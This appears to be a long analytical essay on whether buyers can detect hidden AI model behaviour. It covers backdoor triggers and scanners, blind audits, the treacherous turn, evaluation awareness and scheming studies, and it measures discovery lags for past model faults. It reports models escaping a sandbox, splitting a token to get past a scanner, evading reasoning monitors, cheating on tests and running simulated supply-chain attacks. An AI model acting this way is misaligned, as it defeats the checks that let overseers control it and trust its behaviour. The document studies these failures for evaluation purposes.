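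Another approach is to try inputs until something strange happens. The trading firm Jane Street turned this into a public contest in February 2026. It planted behaviours in three very large models based on DeepSeek-V3 and in a small one for practice. Contestants received the models' weights and could inspect their internal calculations, as one contestant describes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*.

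Another contestant reports the results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people found the practice trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, which was easier than intended because the model often reacted to any mention of pi. Three people worked out the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contestant reports solving some of the models using their weights after prompting had failed. These people knew that each model had a trigger and were looking only for that, whereas a buyer doesn't know whether a model has one.

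### Examining the model's internals

A model that has learned a trigger may hold traces of it in its weights. Models memorise some of their training data, and seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. Microsoft's scanner therefore gets the model to repeat fragments of that data, picks out suspicious strings, and checks whether each one affects the model's calculations as a trigger would. People using the scanner don't need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance.

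According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 20% by the rule of three. The scanner works less well when the planted behaviour varies from answer to answer. Microsoft gives the example of insecure code, which a buyer of a coding assistant would worry about.

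Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for behaviours whose trigger isn't a fixed string. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's everyday behaviour but can't learn the hidden one. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and find where the models differ most.

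In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user enthusiastically praised Harry Potter. The ten groups with the most disagreement scored 0.74 on a scale where a perfect list of the relevant prompts scores 1 and a random list about 0.01. The score was 0.34 for a model that reacted to a fixed string. This gives an investigator a useful lead, but they would still have to work out the trigger. The results also depend on having related prompts in the pool. Haselhorst and colleagues made sure it contained a few, reasoning that any large collection would.

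Other methods monitor the model during use. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal features to distinguish prompts with a trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, they already knew the triggers, and switching off the features rarely stopped the behaviour. Such a monitor might catch a trigger the first time somebody used it, but a buyer couldn't use it to learn beforehand that the trigger existed.

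### Audits for planted objectives

An auditor may have to find a behaviour without knowing whether it has a trigger. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in March 2025 with a blind audit. They trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of doing whatever the automatic scorers used in training would rate highly, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

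*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) allows a larger comparison. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and each given extra training not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

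The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the suspect continued as plain text rather than as a conversation. Tools for examining the internals helped only with some of the easier models, and one made the results considerably worse. Success also depended on how the suspect had been trained. The best tool found the behaviour in over 80% of runs when the suspect had learned it from documents describing it, but was little better than ordinary chat when the suspect had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

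This seems to conflict with the 2025 audit, where the teams with inside access did best. But those teams also had the training data, and they were people with time to follow up a clue, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator often failed to use good evidence. Many of the behaviours in both tests also affected fairly ordinary conversations. Clever prompting can reveal that a model flatters people, but the odds of finding a four-token trigger this way are those in the waiting-time table, unless near misses also set it off.

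### Who can look, and what that makes the property

| Method | What it needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | The data from every stage of training | The developer and any evaluator it admits; anyone, if the data is public |
| Trying inputs | Ordinary access to the model | Any customer |
| Scanning the weights | The weights, specialist skill and suitable hardware | The developer; anyone with the means, if the weights are public |
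| Watching the internals during use | Control of the computers that run the model | The provider, or a buyer who runs the model herself |

A customer who rents a closed model can therefore use only the method that works worst for strings. Publishing the weights helps large buyers more than small ones, because few people can run a model with 671 billion parameters, let alone examine it. Published weights also don't reveal the training data.

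A behaviour with a natural trigger is an experience attribute for the market as a whole, because somebody meets the trigger every day and can tell other buyers. It may still be a credence attribute for a single buyer, such as the firm in Tibet, that has nothing to compare its results with. How quickly the market learns depends on how soon someone recognises the behaviour, and the insecure code might have gone unnoticed for years if CrowdStrike hadn't guessed which words to try.

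Behaviour tied to a date or setting is an experience attribute for people who wait for it to appear, as long as they recognise the failure when it happens. They learn about it slowly, through use. Testers who can imitate the date or setting don't have to wait.

If the trigger is an arbitrary string, the behaviour is a credence attribute for anyone without inside access. More customers or more years of use hardly change this, because the string can always be one token longer. If the string produces a fixed response, the behaviour is close to a search attribute for a buyer with the weights and a good security team, because a scanner finds most such strings. If the string instead makes the model write slightly less secure code, even the developer may not be able to find it.

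## Ask whether the behaviour needs more capability or opportunity than the model has

A model may behave well only because it lacks the ability to misbehave, such as the skill to break into a well-defended network, or the opportunity, such as access to a company's bank account. The buyer usually controls the opportunity, because she decides what to connect the model to. New abilities mostly come with the developer's next version.

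Behaviour that needs more capability or opportunity than the model has is the strongest candidate for a true credence attribute, because the model may act exactly as a well-behaved model would until it can carry out the behaviour. A scanner that looks for a planted phrase won't find the behaviour if no phrase triggers it.

### When a clean record carries no information

The company in the earlier example has a customer-service assistant that handles 1,000 conversations a day. The assistant can look up orders but can't issue refunds. The company considers two possibilities. A sound model would refund only customers who were entitled to it. A waiting model would refund anyone who asked, because happy customers leave good ratings, but only if it had the authority and nobody checked. The company starts out thinking the odds are 99 to 1 that its model is sound.

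Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise such odds after seeing some evidence:

odds after = odds before × L

L, the likelihood ratio, is the chance of the evidence if the model is sound divided by its chance if the model is waiting. As long as the assistant can't issue refunds, a waiting model handles every conversation just as a sound one would, so L is 1. After a year without a problem, the odds are still 99 to 1. Pooling everyone's experience doesn't change the odds either, because each conversation only multiplies them by 1.

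But this holds only if L is exactly 1. If each conversation is independent of the others, n of them multiply the odds by Lⁿ. With L = 1.001, the odds rise to about 269 to 1 after 1,000 conversations. They reach 9,900 to 1 after about 4,600 conversations, which takes less than five days.

The company would get a ratio of 1.001 if a waiting model detectably misbehaved in one conversation in 1,000 and a sound one never misbehaved. The table shows how many clean conversations it takes to multiply the odds by 100 at other rates. It uses the earlier figure of a billion conversations a day for a large provider.

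| How often a waiting model visibly slips | Clean conversations needed | One company | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 5 days | Under a second |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 12.6 years | 7 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 12,600 years | 5 days |
| Never | No number is enough | Never | Never |

The dispute is therefore about whether a model waiting for more capability or opportunity would ever show the behaviour by mistake. If it would, even very rarely, the property is an experience attribute that buyers as a group would slowly learn about through use.

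Whether the conversations are independent tests matters as much as the rate of slips. Suppose the company thinks that half of all waiting models would slip once in 1,000 conversations and the other half never would. A long clean record almost rules out the first kind but provides no evidence against the second, so the chance that the model is waiting falls from 1% to about 0.5%. More conversations can't lower it further, because they all repeat the same test.

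None of this makes a waiting model likely. It means only that the company's opinion has to rest on something other than ordinary use.

### Three versions of the argument

The best-known version is the treacherous turn. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter machines have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter means safer. Researchers then test a very capable AI in a sandbox (a closed computing environment), where it behaves better the smarter it gets. They release it, and it turns on them because it is now strong enough to win. Bostrom adds that the record could improve steadily right up to the turn, so even a good trend would be weak evidence of safety.

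His AI could also behave well at first without pretending. In another of his examples, its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do that by being helpful. Later it works out that it could do so by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Nobody could have discovered this plan earlier, because the AI hadn't thought of it yet.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, predicted that critics would focus on the reasoning in this chapter of Bostrom's book. They could object that if good behaviour never counts in the AI's favour, nobody could prove Bostrom wrong. That objection is fair against anyone who uses the argument to show that disaster is likely, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim about what buyers can learn through use.

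Holden Karnofsky is more interested in how researchers could be fooled. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he gives four reasons why apparent success could mislead them:

- The Lance Armstrong problem: after some new training, researchers catch a model deceiving them less often. It may have become more honest, or better at deceiving, or better at working out when it would get caught. Armstrong won seven Tours de France before investigators established that he had been doping.
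- The King Lear problem: a model may really behave well while people are in control, but that says little about how it would behave if it were in control. Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom.
- The lab mice problem: today's models may be too weak to show the behaviour that researchers want to study.
- The first contact problem: nobody has any experience of systems far more capable than people.

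The King Lear problem is closest to the equal-likelihood argument. In the Armstrong problem, by contrast, the model has been misbehaving all along and people have failed to notice. A buyer can address that by, for example, checking more answers.

Developers can test a model only on inputs where misbehaviour would be safe, but they need it to behave well on inputs where misbehaviour could be catastrophic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. It gets harder as models become more capable, because a model that can hack or manipulate people has dangerous options in more situations, so developers can safely test it in fewer.

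Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless. He is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though Bob has never had one. The model also only has to be safe on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, not on every input.

Bob is a good example because the likelihood ratio is 1 for him too. Carlsmith's confidence must come mostly from what he knows about people in general, many of whom have had a chance to kill a friend and very few of whom have taken it. We have some comparable experience with language models facing small temptations, but very little with large ones.

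### Staging the opportunity

Testers can give a model an opportunity that looks real. For example, the company could connect its assistant to a fake refund system, tell the assistant that nobody audits refunds, and have testers ask for money they aren't entitled to.

Staged tests can be far more informative than ordinary use. Suppose a model that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would do so in 60% of staged tests, and a sound model never would. A clean test, meaning one with no misbehaviour, then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and five clean tests multiply the odds that the model is sound by almost 100. If a waiting model misbehaves in only 1% of tests because it recognises nearly every test, the company needs about 460 clean tests for the same increase.

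OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried this on a large scale. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The two teams measured it by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

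They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. Different researchers had independently built more than 180 test environments so that the tests wouldn't resemble the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

That is a large drop, but 0.4% is still one case in 250, and a few of the remaining failures were serious. On a separate set of conversations that resembled real use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two drops differently, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why the second was smaller.

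One possible reason is that the models detected that they were being tested. The teams could read and edit the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Covert actions became more common when the teams removed remarks about being tested, and rarer when they added such remarks. The training against scheming also made the models more likely to detect tests, so part of the improvement may have come from better detection and would not carry over to real use. OpenAI concedes that training which removes scheming and training which teaches a model to hide it "look the same from the outside".

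In the same article, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the models then in use could suddenly start scheming in a seriously harmful way. A clean record in use couldn't support that statement, because a model waiting for an opportunity to scheme would have the same record as a sound one. The models' chain of thought gives the statement some support, provided they write down their real reasons.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

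Since then, evaluation awareness has become more common. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they're being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in its text. An automated investigator examines the model's internal calculations during staged conversations, and another model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should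 measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a buyer can't correct the test results for evaluation awareness.

A small experiment on a related model gives some idea of how large the effect could be. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a staged task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

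Fable 5.2 also cheated much less across peralice's whole benchmark, at a rate of around 10% against roughly 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task that wasn't designed as bait but happened to have an exploitable flaw, it exploited the flaw. The work took only a couple of days, peralice chose the wording that had looked most revealing in an earlier experiment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, the benchmark alone would have made the new model look far more honest than it may be.

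Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI relies on. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

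The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose mattered most. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about "respecting warnings", but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed the opposite, that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

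So a waiting model may pass a staged test because it recognises the test, and a sound model may fail because it mistakes the test for a different one. Both errors bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1, but staged tests still have some value unless recognition is nearly perfect.

Tests also go out of date, so the company with the fake refund system would have to keep rebuilding it. OpenAI says that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that models can recognise even replays of real conversations as tests if the simulated replies from software tools are inconsistent.

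Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is a good check when the behaviour can occur in real use. Volkswagen's engines, for example, turned on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and polluted up to 40 times more on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on the road and working out how the cheating device operated. But nobody can safely run the equivalent of a road test for a model that might take over a power grid, and an AI's internals are harder to understand than an engine's.

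### Practising on planted flaws

Researchers can train a flaw into a test model and see whether their methods find it. To imitate a model that waits for an opportunity, they could train an assistant to give improper refunds only when it has the authority to issue them and no auditor is checking, then see whether anyone can discover this without giving it that authority. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has run a similar exercise, using an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it can.

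Such exercises are meant to measure how strongly a clean result suggests that a model is sound. If a method finds 58% of planted flaws and never raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 1/0.42, or about 2.4. The company's estimate of the chance of a flaw would fall from 1% to 0.42%.

That 58% is the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, but the calculation would come out worse in practice. AuditBench's investigator made ten guesses about every model, so it would also have made ten false guesses about a sound one. The planted behaviours were also mostly visible in ordinary conversation, whereas a model that misbehaves only when it gets the opportunity may show no sign of it there.

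Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. A flaw that researchers add in a short burst of training may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually over the whole of training, or it may be more superficial. A method that finds every planted flaw might therefore still miss natural ones. Failing to find a planted flaw is more informative, because it shows that when the method finds nothing in a commercial model, that is little evidence that the model has no flaws.

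### Reading the model's reasoning

If a waiting model differs from a sound one, the difference should be in its weights, even when their behaviour is identical. An investigator who could find the difference there wouldn't need to wait for the model to get an opportunity. This is the most promising reply in principle, because it doesn't depend on fooling the model.

The chain of thought is the easiest part to read, and so far it has often been surprisingly revealing. The OpenAI and Apollo study relied on it, and models have written in it that they were about to get round a security check. But OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra-class models could evade the software that monitors their reasoning when testers instructed them to. The evasion seemed largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Mowshowitz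 quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

Training can also make this evidence unreliable. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down but keep acting on them. OpenAI and other researchers have recommended against such training.

Inspecting the model's internal calculations avoids this problem but raises others. Carlsmith thinks it may be too hard to get a complete enough picture to rule out missing something important. Very capable systems may also use concepts that people can't follow. In Bostrom's example of the sponsor, an early inspection would find only a harmless-sounding wish to make the sponsor happy.

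Hardly any buyer can see a model's full reasoning. Apollo needed special permission to see o3's, and OpenAI limited how much it could see and for how long. If reading a model's internals ever works, the property will become a search attribute for the developer and any evaluators it gives access to, and everyone else will have to rely on their reports.

### Small occasions before large ones

The remaining reply is that perfect waiting is difficult, because the model has to judge correctly, every time, whether it would succeed. Weak models judge many things badly, so some of them will probably try too early and get caught. The inclination behind the behaviour may also show in smaller ways. An assistant that would give improper refunds to please customers might already be promising them discounts that don't exist. In either case the likelihood ratio is above 1, so buyers do learn something from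 use.

There is a good deal of evidence for this, because models have misbehaved in ways they would presumably have avoided if they were biding their time. The covert actions of o3 and o4-mini were mostly not subtle. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI says that in another set of AISI runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network, though nobody had given it explicit rules for using the open internet.

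However, a model gets caught only if it misjudges whether it will be detected or doesn't try to hide. These failures show that not all of today's models reliably wait until they can misbehave undetected, but they are weaker evidence about a later model that judges well. Developers also train away the misconduct they see, which brings back the Armstrong problem.

Carlsmith points out that a model that lies or cheats on its tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world when it gets the chance. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that systems of intermediate ability, meant to follow instructions safely, leave more room for error because nobody needs to trust them to pursue their own long-term goals as hard as they can. If he is right, a model can have minor flaws without waiting for a chance to do something much worse, so finding those flaws should alarm a buyer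 less than it otherwise might.

### When new abilities bring new conduct

The gradual view predicts that new misconduct will arrive in small steps as models improve. Two cases from 2026 are useful for testing it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work on its own for very long periods. It had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI tested the model and let some staff use it under monitoring, and it then misbehaved in ways the tests had not caught.

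In one case, staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly and to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which tell participants to post results on GitHub, a public site. Its sandbox blocked access to GitHub, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the results. Earlier models had given up on posting to GitHub.

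In another case, a scanner spotted an access token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the token. It was open about doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. When it replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

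This is fairly encouraging for the question of waiting models, because the failures appeared within a limited trial and people recognised them. Testing had missed the failures and they appeared only in use, so for OpenAI they resembled experience attributes. For outside customers, they would have been credence attributes until OpenAI published its account.

The other case is a comparison between models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of whether a model, given a cybersecurity exercise to complete, would attack targets without permission by planting malicious code in software that other people download (a supply-chain attack). Other language models simulated everything around it, so its actions didn't affect the real world. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks.

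Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

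It often asked for permission first, which the other two never did, and got an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

Astra was also much more capable. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that it solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while Sol never did. We can't tell from the rates of completed attacks whether Sol would have behaved like Astra if it had been able to, because each rate is the share of runs in which a model tries, multiplied by the share of tries that succeed. A difference in ability alone could produce rates of 6.3% and 29.2%, if both models tried in 30% of runs and Sol succeeded in 21% of its tries and Astra in 97.3%. A difference in disposition alone could produce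 the same rates, if both models succeeded every time they tried and Astra tried nearly five times as often.

AISI reports that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activities, which is some evidence that it tried more often. But a model that sees no way to break in may never try, so how often it tries also depends on its ability.

Counting attempts wouldn't settle this either, because the models have different weights, and the training that made Astra more capable may also have made it more willing. A better experiment would keep the weights fixed and add the ability, for example by giving Sol a working method of attack. If Sol used the method, it already had the disposition before it gained the ability.

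The long-running model raises a similar problem. Earlier models apparently also set out to post on GitHub but gave up. They may have had the same inclination and lacked only persistence. But giving up when a sandbox blocks the way is also a disposition, and OpenAI presumably wanted it, so the new training may have removed a good disposition rather than uncovered a bad one.

OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result to AISI's. The company's safety overview says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, and Astra also did much better than Sol in the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. Both sets of results could be right, because the scenarios differ and Astra may have learned to avoid accidents like the break-in. A later update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability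 across settings. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. As in the warnings test, it could have made Astra look better or worse than it would be in real use.

### Granting the opportunity in small amounts

The company still has to decide whether to let its assistant issue refunds. It can't read the model's internals, and the model may soon detect that the company's test refund system is fake. The company can start by allowing up to 50 refunds a day, of at most $20 each, and have someone check a random sample.

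If the model generally tends to please customers at the company's expense, this will probably show within days, because the tendency would apply to $20 as well as to $2,000. For that kind of flaw, the small limit turns a credence attribute into an experience attribute. But a model that holds back until the sums are larger would behave well under the small limit, and the company would not discover the flaw. Raising the limit after a good month would then be a mistake, unless the company could also afford a bad month at the new limit.

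The limit is useful whichever kind of model the company has, because it caps losses at $1,000 a day. The company should lower it back to $20 when the provider releases a new version.

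## Measure how long users took to find past problems

A buyer can compare the earlier estimates of how long use should take to reveal a fault with past cases. A fault's discovery lag is the time from when it first reaches users to when people publicly recognise it. In ten recent cases, the lag ranged from zero to more than eight months, but such a list leaves out every problem that nobody has found yet.

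### Four dates

To measure a discovery lag, a buyer needs four dates:

- Release: the day the faulty version reached users. Release notes usually give this for a new model, but often not for a small update or a bug.
- First known report: the earliest dated complaint that describes the behaviour. Forums, social media and public bug trackers are the places to look, and a more thorough search can only move this date earlier.
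- Public recognition: the first time a news outlet, a well-known researcher or the developer publicly describes the behaviour as more than one user's bad luck.
- Acknowledgement or fix: the day the developer admits the fault or corrects it. Status pages and post-mortems (accounts of what went wrong) often give both.

The lag is the time from a model's release to public recognition of a fault. The date of the first report helps explain a long lag. If that report also came late, users probably didn't notice the fault, but if it came early, people noticed and nobody connected their complaints.

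Release dates and first reports are missing most often. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) lists the day a model deleted a user's files and the news reports that followed, but the model's release date appears only in an article that the entry quotes. A lag calculated from the database's own dates would start on the day of the harm, which can come long after release.

The last date may become easier to find. In September 2026, OpenAI set up a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting worrying model behaviour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). But a report's date shows when the company published, and the company may have known about the behaviour for months by then.

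### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, ChatGPT users began sharing screenshots of the chatbot praising whatever they wrote. The cause was an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

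OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release. Its offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The launch process included no test for flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide.

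OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. Those who got the update seemed to like it, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people rate flattering answers higher. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it measured much the same thing that the training had just increased.

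Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly reported flattery, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. But they knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, and they probably had less reason than an ordinary user to enjoy praise for a plan they had made up as a test. OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers than to a few people's impressions, which it now calls the wrong decision.

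Users liked the update in the A/B test but complained about it a few days later. In the test, each person judged only their own conversations. After the release, people could also see ChatGPT praising strangers, and flattery is much easier to recognise when the praise is for someone else's bad idea. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so striking examples turned up quickly.

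OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its launch process and treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Willison (2025) had criticised OpenAI's first statement as thin, but compared this longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

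Users took about four days to find the sudden increase in GPT-4o's flattery. That figure doesn't cover any flattery before the increase. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI staff had been discussing its risk of flattery "for a while".

### Faults that users noticed within days

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. The next day, the investor Matt Shumer posted that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He had given Sol a clean-up task in Codex's most autonomous mode. According to the AI Incident Database, one of Sol's agents misread `$HOME`, which stands for the user's own folder, and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it.

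A second developer posted a similar complaint three days later. By 15 July, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) had described three separate accounts. On 16 July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said the deletions had happened in a "handful" of reported cases, most commonly when the user had given the model full access and left the protections off. Sottiaux said the model had tried to use `$HOME` as the name of a temporary folder, then deleted the user's real home folder by mistake.

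This failure was very rare, but people found it within a day because nobody could overlook it. Some could have learned of the risk earlier, since OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* mentions that OpenAI had already given warnings. For anyone who read and believed those warnings, the risk was a search attribute, meaning one that buyers can check before purchase.

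The lag also depends on how broadly the buyer defines the fault. A forum thread copied on longform.social lists earlier complaints about Codex, including an attempt to delete a whole system in September 2025 and the loss of 6 GB of unrelated files that October. These are users' own accounts of earlier models. If the fault is defined as "Codex deletes files it shouldn't", the first known report came ten months before Sol existed.

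Grok, xAI's chatbot, started sending some users nonsense in August 2026. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026) describes one user who asked for a PDF file and received several paragraphs of nonsense. Users noticed the fault on a Wednesday morning, and complaints soon filled Grok's Reddit forum. The news site TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the fault and thought it probably affected few users. xAI didn't reply to TechCrunch, and its status page showed no incident, so the day the fault began is unknown.

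In one case the developer found a problem before its users did. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes the safety report that OpenAI published the same day. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its length-adjusted score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. A user would probably not have noticed such a small drop from her own conversations.

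### Faults that took weeks or months

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models made some answers worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one bug sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. Users complained early in August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from the usual complaints.

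On 29 August, a routine change sent more requests to the wrong servers. Two days later, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% for an hour. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the change. It began to roll out a fix on 4 September and described the bug publicly on 9 September in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025).

Several things slowed Anthropic down. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its test scores barely showed the problem. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users got many bad answers while others got none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

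Another of the bugs sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers. Anthropic introduced it on 25 August and removed it on 2 September, after 8 days, compared with 30 days for the misrouting. This is an unusually good comparison because the company and the models were largely the same. It suggests that faults are easier to find when they are visible in a single answer, but the misrouting was also rare until 29 August, which may explain part of the difference.

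Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to save time | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

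The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most sessions. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints in *Fortune* on 14 April, when the public had noticed that Claude Code seemed worse but did not know why. By then, Anthropic had dealt with the first two changes and had not yet made the third.

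A harmless habit took longer to become widely known. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI measured the rise that month, after a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to count them, but the company wasn't very concerned. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins, or about 78 times as many goblins per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

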